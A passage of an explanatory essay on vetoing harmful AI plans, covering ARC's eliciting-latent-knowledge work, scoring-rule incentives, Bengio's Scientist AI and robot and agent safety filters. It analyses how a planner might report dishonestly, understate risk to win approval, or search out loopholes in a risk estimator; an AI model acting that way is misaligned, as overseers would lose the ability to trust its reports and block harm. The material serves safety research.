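People might recognise a correct translation when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe. Discovering the rules might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code running and a video of the result, people might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. Without a procedure for recognising the right match, developers must still train a reporter on labelled examples, which may produce a human simulator.

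### How likely the bad reporter is

None of this proves that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The breaker only has to describe a possible case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues adopted this standard because they fear that methods suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones. They also expect to make faster progress with simple imagined cases than with real networks. The standard is sensible when searching for a method that always works, but the game doesn't show how likely failure is, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a particular reporter.

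According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment usually think either that reporters trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly, or that people can manage with weaker AI systems until those systems help find something better. People could break the weaker systems' work into pieces they can check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees with the optimists about simple cases. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) suggests several small test worlds, such as a grid in which a robot protects a diamond monitored by two cameras and a pressure plate. ARC sees very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a translator in these worlds. This fits the argument about complexity, in which translation becomes the more complex option only when the predictor is large.

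Developers might therefore train an honest reporter for a simple predictor and then update the two together in small steps. Many machine-learning researchers similarly think that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because that requires smaller changes than becoming dishonest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of making predictions. Even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first, the reporter needs a whole new part to translate it, and a human simulator might be easier to add. The reporter could end up translating some of the predictor's knowledge and guessing what people would believe about the rest.

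Language models could make honest reporting either harder or easier. They learn to predict what people write, so much of a human simulator may already exist inside them before anyone trains a reporter. The same text teaches them human concepts, which should make translation easier. Reasoning alone can't determine which effect is larger, and researchers have since run experiments on getting models to reveal what they know. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero respond to the problem by trying to make the predictor's own answers honest.

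Some harms come to light later, which also gives a harm veto an advantage that the SmartVault lacks. The clinic can test its vaccines in a laboratory, which would give it correct labels for cases in which the display had shown a normal temperature and staff had suspected nothing. Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would favour the direct translator. The remaining danger is a reporter that predicts the laboratory's result, because it would be wrong if a plan also interfered with the test. The clinic's method isn't available for harms that no one ever discovers, or that are too catastrophic to collect examples of.

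Christiano, who co-wrote the report, did not regard the problem as hopeless. He gave it perhaps a 50% chance of having a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### From honest answers to normal reasons

By November 2022 ARC had changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the predictor's forecast arises for the normal reason. In training, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but that explanation no longer applies. A veto could reject the plan for that reason, even without a reporter that could explain what had happened instead.

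Such a veto would need a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations inside a large network, and a test of whether a new case falls under one. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They found that some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

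Treating abnormal reasons as a warning sign can also cause false alarms. A commenter on the forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* objected that in important cases, such as finding a safe cure for cancer, people typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. If the clinic's agent found an entirely new way to keep vaccines cold, the veto might block it. An ARC researcher replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, counted such false alarms among the most serious objections.

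Matolcsi also considers a vault planner that hires people or builds another AI to do the work. The planner may then succeed because its helpers pursue the goal they were given, and that explanation would hold whether or not they used legitimate means. In a 2026 reply, Christiano agreed and added that the planner itself would be uncertain whether an AI it had built was aligned. Eliciting latent knowledge can't resolve that uncertainty, since even a perfectly honest planner can only report what it knows.

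*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating the probability of rare outputs, a task that Matolcsi's companion post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, lists beside anomaly detection. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of finding no failures. ARC hopes to calculate the failure rate from the structure of the network and then train the model to lower that rate. This would be more useful for building a safer planner than for vetoing a particular plan, because the estimate covers a range of situations.

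The results so far are a long way from that. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a calculation can beat random testing for a simple type of untrained neural network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates. Training adds structure that the calculation must account for, and ARC plans to record this structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour, and the same might be true of a finished network. ARC admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying and using such structure.

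In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, again ARC's executive director, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, and the second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to do it. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

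## Mathematical results on honest forecasts of harm

Developers could also leave the planner's internal state alone and try to make an honest forecast the most rewarding one. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to pay experts for telling the truth. Their results assume a forecaster that maximises its expected payment. A trained network only roughly maximises its expected reward, but the results still show which forecasts training would reinforce.

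### Penalties for inaccurate forecasts

A scoring rule rates a forecast once the outcome is known. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, Brier first suggested such rules in 1950 for weather forecasts. A rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) illustrate the difference with the example of paying an expert $5 for any forecast, which is proper but gives no incentive to be accurate.

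A squared-error penalty is strictly proper. Suppose the planner believes that switching off the clinic's backup freezer will spoil the vaccines with probability *p*, and reports *r*. It pays (1 − *r*)² if the vaccines spoil and *r*² if they don't, so its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only if the report is honest.

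In the clinic, *p* is 0.027 and the harm threshold is 0.01, so an honest report gets the switch-off vetoed, while a report just under 0.01 gets it approved. If the developers score the forecast whether or not the switch-off is approved, the lie raises the expected penalty by (0.027 − 0.01)², or about 0.0003. That is tiny compared with the penalty of 1 for ruling out an event that then happens. The planner does better by lying if approval is worth more than 0.0003 to it.

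Developers could multiply every penalty by 1,000, so that this lie would add about 0.3 to the expected penalty. Reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.011 would still add only 0.001, but lies that small do little damage.

### Plans that never run

Usually, developers can't score the forecast in both cases. If the veto blocks the switch-off, the backup stays on and nobody learns whether the vaccines would have spoiled without it. As Chen, Kash and colleagues put it in the earlier *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the forecasts for actions that nobody chose become counterfactuals. The planner's expected score then depends heavily on how developers treat vetoed plans:

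| Scoring method | Honest report (vetoed) | Report just under 0.01 (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in both cases | −0.0263 | −0.0266 |
| Penalty only if the plan runs | 0 | −0.0266 |
| Bonus of 1, minus the penalty, only if the plan runs | 0 | +0.9734 |

With the second method, a planner that cares only about its score prefers a veto, because a veto avoids an expected penalty of 0.0015. It would even exaggerate the risk of leaving the backup on to get one. But if the planner values approval at more than about 0.027, it does better by lying to get it. The penalty is also badly targeted, since about 99% of it comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and only 1% from the false forecast.

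The bonus in the third method would make no difference in ordinary forecasting, because the forecaster would receive it whatever the forecast. Here the planner receives the bonus only if its plan is approved, so it has a strong incentive to lie even if it gains nothing else from approval.

The same problem arises in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several actions and someone uses the forecasts to choose one. Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 and suggested cancelling the bets on every action not chosen. Othman and Sandholm later showed that this fails to reward accuracy. Chen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a company that will invest in solar or wind power, depending on which is more likely to make a profit according to the market. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, which currently give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance.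 The last expert to take part agrees about wind but gives solar only a 1/3 chance.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they improved only the forecast for solar. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind because the company never tests that claim, and the company ends up with the worse investment.

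### Running vetoed plans at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if the decision maker has some chance of taking each action, whatever the experts forecast. Otherwise, two experts could disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report would then have the same expected score for both, so the same report would be best for both, and it cannot match both beliefs. There are rare exceptions when there is only one expert.

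Conversely, if every action has some chance of being taken, the decision maker can restore strict honesty by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. For example, a veto could let one in 1,000 blocked plans run at random and multiply the penalty by 1,000 when one runs. On average, the planner would then face the same penalties as if developers scored every forecast, and the lie about the freezer would again raise its expected penalty by about 0.0003.

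This risk would be acceptable for the clinic, because each blocked switch-off would add only 0.000027 to the chance of spoiled vaccines. But if each plan had a 0.5 chance of causing a catastrophe and the veto let through one in 1,000 at random, 1,000 proposals would have about a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Letting through one in a million would be safer, but training would then hardly ever include the enormous penalty that honesty depends on. A veto on the most dangerous acts therefore can't reasonably ensure strict honesty this way.

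Harmless trials are a better option where they exist. The clinic could fill the freezers with worthless vials, switch off the backup, and score the planner's forecast against what happens to the vials.

Some methods rely less on actual randomness. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters needn't know the decision rule as long as they trust that every action is possible. However, a planner that learned from many vetoes might discover that the dangerous plans never run. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes how a rule with no randomness can be strictly proper if forecasters report simultaneously without seeing each other's reports, because no forecaster knows which decision the reports will jointly produce. A veto could pool forecasts from several models in this way, but copies of the same model might predict each other's reports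 too well.

### A planner that gains from approval

Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their scores, so random tests don't remove the planner's interest in approval. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies forecasters who also care about the decision. In one example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks a relative of the hall's owner for a rain forecast. Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal only if the forecaster's payment equals a proper score minus their own gain from the decision.

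The mayor therefore has to know that gain. If the mayor knows it only to within δ, the forecaster can profit from a lie by at most 2δ, but even a small profit can be a reason to tell a large lie. Under the squared-error penalty, misstating a probability by 0.01 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001. If developers underestimate the value of approval by slightly more than that, a planner could get a plan approved when its true harm probability is 0.02. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the incentive to lie but, as Boutilier notes, would not remove it.

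Boutilier also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, as it does with rain. This is true of part of the clinic's forecast. The main freezer either fails or keeps running regardless of the backup, so developers can always score the planner's estimate of 0.03. They can't always score the 0.9 chance that a failure spoils the vaccines with the backup off, so that number would have to come from another source.

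When developers can score only the plans that run, they could deduct an amount from the planner's reward for each approval. Suppose approval is worth 0.05 to the planner and the deduction is 0.0401. The remaining 0.0099 equals the expected penalty for an honest forecast at the threshold. The planner then gains about 0.008 overall if it proposes leaving the backup on and reports the risk honestly, but loses about 0.017 if it gets the switch-off approved by understating the risk. It therefore does better to report that the switch-off is too risky.

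This doesn't contradict the theorem about random actions, because the planner still has no incentive to say how far a plan exceeds the threshold. A veto doesn't require that information. The fee must be about right, though. If approval is really worth 0.07, the planner again gains by lying. Nobody can currently measure what approval is worth to a large trained network, and the value probably differs from plan to plan. The penalty also has no deterrent effect if the harm is never discovered.

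### Payment in shares

Developers could instead ask the planner to recommend a plan and reward the planner based on the results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine an expert whose recommendation the decision maker always follows. They prove that a scoring rule can reward the expert for recommending the best action and for correctly stating that action's expected value to the decision maker. But the rule can't also strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome forecast, such as the probability of a particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation.

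The distortion arises because some actions are easier to predict than others. If the best action has four equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome, then under Brier's rule an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert therefore recommends the bad action and predicts its outcome correctly.

A harm veto typically needs the probability of one kind of outcome separately from the plan's overall value, and this theorem rules that out. The probability and the overall value coincide only if the operators care only about avoiding that outcome.

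Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the workable payments amount to offering the expert shares in the project at a range of prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it seems to be worth, so the purchases reveal the project's expected value. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. The equivalent for the clinic's planner would be a reward that rises and falls with everything the operators value, including the vaccines. This would already give the planner a reason to protect the vaccines, but shares would not cover side effects that the developers left out of the reward, and a veto is most useful for those.

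### A committee of theories

These difficulties would largely disappear if the forecaster had nothing to gain from the decision. A separate predictor, trained only to explain data, might meet that condition. Its forecasts could still be wrong, so the veto would need a rule for how cautiously to treat them.

Bengio and colleagues, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the veto averages the theories' forecasts, the incorrect ones can outweigh the correct one. If it uses the most pessimistic forecast, it never underestimates the harm, but one absurd theory can block every action. They therefore use the most pessimistic forecast among only the theories that remain plausible, as measured by the Bayesian posterior, which combines a theory's initial weight with how well it explains the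 data.

For the clinic, the committee might look like this:

| Chance that the main freezer fails | Weight after seeing the data | Harm probability with the backup off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.0045 |
| 0.03 (correct) | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The weighted average is about 0.009, so a veto that used it would approve the switch-off.

The paper's Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The veto multiplies each theory's weight by its forecast probability of harm and uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this forecast is at least as high as the true probability. The proposition doesn't specify how many are enough. In the table, the first theory still has the largest product, so the veto would use 0.0045 and allow the switch-off.

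Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independence, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The veto ranks theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. If α is less than δ times the correct theory's initial weight, the veto never underestimates the probability of harm, with probability at least 1 − δ.

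Suppose the three theories began with equal weights and the clinic accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.0167. With α at 0.016, the veto keeps the first two theories, uses a probability of 0.027 and blocks the switch-off. If the clinic accepts only a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0033. The veto then also keeps the third theory and uses 0.27, ten times the true probability.

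Both propositions assume that the correct theory is on the committee. If no member's theory includes the vaccines, the committee will unanimously predict no harm to them.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard problem called a bandit. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and its average payout depends on how they match a hidden pattern. The agent begins by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and updates its beliefs after each payout. It seeks high payouts, but if a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death.

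A guardrail checks each arm before the agent can choose it. The guardrail uses the same beliefs as the agent, so it is a small example of a veto that draws on the planner's own model. It calculates the risk directly, so it doesn't rely on the agent to report the risk honestly. The harm also depends on the payouts that the agent is already trying to predict, so the agent's model has to include it.

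Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes. A guardrail that knew the hidden pattern, included for comparison, almost eliminated deaths when the harm threshold was low enough. A guardrail that used the average forecast also prevented deaths at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it allowed many deaths, and the agent generally earned less than with the fully informed guardrail.

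The performance of the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and the agent earned more but died often. At the highest threshold, deaths came so early that they reduced earnings too. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the average forecast, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the one with a low α, even though the experiment violated the proposition's assumptions.

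These results are not strong evidence that the bounds work better than an average forecast with a low threshold. With a large α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms, those with a 0.5 chance of exploding.

The bandit was also an easy case because a computer can check all 1,024 patterns, which nobody can do for all theories of the real world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the calculation. They list excessive caution and how to find a suitably pessimistic theory among the unsolved problems.

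### Tampering and loopholes

The committee learns about harm from records, which may be wrong. One theory might predict when vaccines spoil, and another the spoilage times recorded in the clinic's log. While the log is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't favour the first. If someone falsifies the log, the data favour the second. The SmartVault's two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, present the same ambiguity.

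Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small α offers some protection, because the veto will very probably keep both theories until the log first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as a harm, the veto can block the first attempt. Once tampering has succeeded, the falsified data may remove the first theory from the committee.

The bounds also assume an exact calculation, so they don't cover the errors of a neural network that approximates it. These errors lead to the open problem mentioned earlier, that a planner with a stake in the decision can learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, even if the estimator has no stake itself. If the estimator wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, with independent errors, a planner that tries 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of finding one that passes.

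### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, describes how developers might train a predictor with no stake in outcomes, a design they call Scientist AI. Its training data distinguish facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records that someone made a claim. If a Flat Earth website says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website said so, and the predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. A veto can then use the predictor's estimate of whether the vaccines will spoil, rather than its estimate of what a person would say about them.

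Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. The developers fix the dataset before training and may not choose between versions of the predictor according to what happened after deployment. They may use later observations only in a new dataset to train a new predictor. A forecast therefore earns the same score whether or not the plan runs, which removes the incentive problem with vetoed plans. The predictor must still generalise correctly from past data to plans that nobody has tried.

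Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality mathematically as a symmetry between futures that were equally likely beforehand. In one example, a number drifts up or down, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training was neutral in this sense.

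The predictor also serves as the guardrail, using the rule described earlier that compares acting with abstaining. The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. The design sets a limit on the total increase in the log-odds of harm over the deployment. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed that limit.

Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, is

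P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible predictors are sorted into bands with similar training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most *R* × *C*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

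The short proof applies these limits to each band and sums them. The result is therefore only as strong as the argument that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000 errors.

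The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors could easily have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might make the same error on thousands of messages, which would make *R* far larger. *R* is also hard to measure because random predictors almost never have losses as low as those training produces. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

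This argument does not cover the freezer, because a single underestimate is enough to spoil the vaccines. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also measure danger by the forecasts of an ideal Bayesian predictor with the same data, and that predictor may also fail to recognise a hazard. The theorem is about predictors that systematically hide harm, so it does not protect against a model that omits the vaccines or underestimates a freezer's failure rate.

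Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain an outcome, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Those estimates feed into the forecast, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the training loss. However, some of the predictor's knowledge might not be expressible in words. They argue that hiding a serious harm would still require the coordinated errors that their theorem makes unlikely, which again depends on *C* and *R*.

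The design is also far from a finished system. The paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into facts and claims but gives no complete method. To build the full design, developers would have to train the predictor from scratch as a second large model, although its designers think experiments with an existing language model could be informative.

### The cost of a separate predictor

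Scientist AI replaces the planner's forecasts with those of a separate predictor, so the veto covers a harm the planner predicts only if the predictor has learned to predict it too. If the clinic's planner has learned from experience that the main freezer often fails after a power cut, but the predictor's training data don't include those failures, the veto may allow a plan that the planner predicts is risky. The developers would have to keep adding the planner's observations to that data and retraining the predictor.

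In return, the predictor may not share the planner's errors, although training both on the same data would reduce this advantage.

The planner's forecast could still be useful as evidence. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor treat untrusted text as a claim by a particular source. If the planner reports a harm probability of 0.001, the predictor could consider how accurate the planner's earlier reports were and what the planner gains from approval. If the planner benefits from approval, a low figure should count for little, and an admission that its plan is dangerous should count for much more.

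## Experiments in which a veto runs a world model

A veto that runs the planner's world model directly doesn't depend on honest reports from the planner, but the model still has to predict the harm, and the system has to respond sensibly to the prediction. Researchers have tested such checks on robots since 2014 and more recently on language-model agents.

### Robots that simulate their next action

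Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built the consequence engine, the simulator described earlier that checks a robot's next action. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes the first trials. A small wheeled robot drove towards a goal past a virtual hole, while another robot, standing in for a person, headed for the hole. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot kept to its usual safe actions. Otherwise it took the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person, even if that risked a collision. The robot kept the "person" out of the hole in every run.

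With two people in danger, the robot did much worse. In 33 runs it saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had enough time to save one. The engine kept re-evaluating the options, so the robot sometimes set off towards one person, turned towards the other, and reached neither. A veto that checks each action separately could cause a similar failure. It might let the clinic's agent take the vaccines out of a failing freezer and then block the command that starts the backup.

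A later experiment helps show how much a simulator's errors matter. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) had a robot cross a corridor where five other robots were moving. For each possible next move, the engine simulated all six robots for 7.5 to 15 seconds and marked the move as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimetres. In 54 runs with real robots, the engine cut the share of time spent in danger from 25.2% to 2.0%, but increased the crossing time from 20 seconds to 32. In 88 runs entirely in simulation, the share fell from 22.3% to 0.35%. The engine's model matched the world exactly in the simulated runs, so most of the remaining danger to the real robot probably came from differences between the model and reality.

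The conditions were unusually favourable. A motion-capture system tracked every robot precisely, and all the robots ran the same controller, so the engine could predict what the others would do by running their code, which is impossible with people.

In these robots, the planner and the safety check did not share a world model. In the corridor, a fixed formula scored each position by how close it was to the goal, and only the safety check used the simulator. The group's later humanoid robot had a separate "ethical layer" with its own simulator, which included a copy of the robot's controller. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) explain that engineers can inspect and verify a separate layer independently of the controller. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the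 wheeled robot's engine evaluated every possible action on a grid, while the humanoid's evaluated only a sample.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Engineers can write a simulator for wheeled robots on a flat floor, but writing one for a bag of sweets that might spill is much harder. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a learned world model instead. Its latent safety filters work on the model's latent state, a compressed internal description of what the robot's cameras show. A small classifier learns from labelled images to recognise latent states in which a failure has already happened.

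The filter must also recognise when a failure has become unavoidable. It does this by giving each latent state *z* a safety value:

V(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over actions *a* of V(*z′*) }

Here ℓ(*z*) is the classifier's score, which is negative for a failure, and *z′* is the state that the world model predicts after action *a*. The safety value V is therefore the worst score on the best path still available. Suppose a state with a tilting block scores 0.5 because the block hasn't fallen yet, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.8. The first state then also has a value of −0.8, and the filter treats failure as unavoidable. In one recorded sequence, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

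The filter predicts the outcome of the planner's proposed action and overrides the action if the resulting value, V, is too low. It then substitutes the safest action it can find, so it can do more than a veto. A pure veto would need a stricter test, because a state is safe under V if some action could still prevent harm, and a veto cannot take that action.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The planner was DreamerV3, a program that learns to act by practising inside its own world model, and the filter used that same world model. The planner had been penalised in training for toppling blocks, but it still toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

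This is the most direct evidence from robotics for the proposal. The planner's model contained enough information to prevent almost half of the planner's accidents, and the filter extracted it without querying the planner. However, the experiment had few runs, and the researchers had trained the world model together with the failure classifier, which would help keep information about toppled blocks in the model.

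How the filter uses the world model also matters. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues built another filter on the same world model and classifier. This filter estimated the risk of an accident and blocked actions above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled blocks in 28% of runs. Halving the threshold reduced this only to 22%, and the robot then failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

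On a real robot arm, the researchers tested a latent safety filter with an open bag of Skittles. One of the controllers had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag used in those demonstrations had been secretly sealed, so nothing fell out and the controller never learned that lifting it this way could cause a spill. The filter's separate world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, and in all but one of the remaining spills the robot lost less than 5% of the bag's contents. The filter helped because its model had data that the controller lacked, and a veto limited to the planner's own knowledge would have lacked that data too.

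### When search finds the model's errors

A planner tends to choose plans whose harm its world model underestimates, and this effect grows with the number of plans it considers. Suppose the clinic's planner considers 100 plans that would endanger the vaccines but save more energy than any safe plan. It discards every plan that its world model predicts to be harmful, but the model misses the harm in 2% of such plans. The chance that the model misses the harm in at least one of the 100 is 87%, and if it does, the planner will propose one of those plans.

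A veto that queries the same model gets the same prediction and approves the plan. If the veto used a separate model that also missed 2% of harms, independently of the first, the chance that any of the 100 plans got past both models would be about 4%. Models trained on similar data would share some errors, which would reduce this benefit.

Missing data can make a filter either too strict or too lenient. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of a car on data without right turns, and the filter treated a crash as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When asked to predict the result of driving into that area, the model showed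 the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere, so a search for safe actions could easily select that drive.

Seo and colleagues address this with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting settings. The models' predictions tend to match where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. If five models all give a freezer a 0.5 chance of failing, their predictions match even though the outcome is uncertain, whereas a mix of 0s and 1s shows that the models have not learned enough to predict the outcome. The filter measures only this disagreement between models, and treats a prediction as a failure when the disagreement is too high. The researchers set the limit using recordings that the models had not trained on, so that familiar situations would rarely exceed it.

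They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of the planner's own behaviour. Each method then faced 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
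| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| The same, avoiding disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, avoiding all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The ensemble prevented a third of the failures that the ordinary filter allowed, apparently because it kept the robot in situations that the world model predicted well, which the ordinary filter did not do. The model's average error was about 59 without a filter, 60 with the ordinary filter and 43 with the ensemble. Avoiding every kind of uncertainty reduced failures slightly more, but the robot then completed fewer tasks safely than it did with no filter.

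Penalties that only make the safety value more pessimistic worked less well. Seo and colleagues tested two standard ones, and the robot failed in 33% and 41% of runs, compared with 30% for the ordinary filter. A general bias towards caution seems less useful than information about where the model's predictions are unreliable.

The experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by sharing, because it never compares the planner's model with an independently trained one. The members of an ensemble also learn from the same data. If none of the clinic's records included a freezer failure after a power cut, the models' predictions about one would probably differ, and the filter would detect that. But if a faulty sensor had recorded those failures as harmless, the models could all make the same wrong prediction. Blocking unfamiliar plans would also block good new ideas, as critics of mechanistic anomaly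 detection pointed out.

### Language models that predict consequences

SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, uses a language model as its world model. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The change fixes the immediate problem, but other programs may depend on the old version.

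SafePred gives its predictor a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety policies. The predictor describes the action's immediate effect and its likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists any policies it would violate. It doesn't simulate the later steps one at a time, because errors would build up. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred vetoes the action and gives the agent an explanation as advice. The agent must then propose something else, and it also revises its plan.

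In the main tests, GPT-4o acted as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor, so the two did not share a model. On a benchmark in which websites contain hidden malicious instructions, SafePred raised the share of tasks without a policy violation from 54.8% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, which covers misuse and mistakes in ordinary computer tasks, it raised the share from 87% to 99%. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks.

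These large gains mostly concern immediate risks. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so the unprotected agent broke a policy in only three. A simple safety instruction in the prompt also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed almost nothing. Three tasks are too few to show whether SafePred is good at predicting delayed harm.

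Another group retested SafePred in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and got much less favourable results. SafePred detected only 37% of the unsafe action sequences in SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and raised false alarms on 44% of the safe ones. The group tested it as a competitor to their own system and in a different format, so the results may understate what SafePred can do. But the results do suggest that its performance depends heavily on the setting.

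DreamGuard uses a small world model that is separate from the agent. The model compresses everything that has happened so far into a fixed-size state and predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. It then gives one score for immediate danger and another for accumulated risk. DreamGuard can pause or block an action but cannot suggest a replacement, so it closely matches the definition of a harm veto. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for SafePred.

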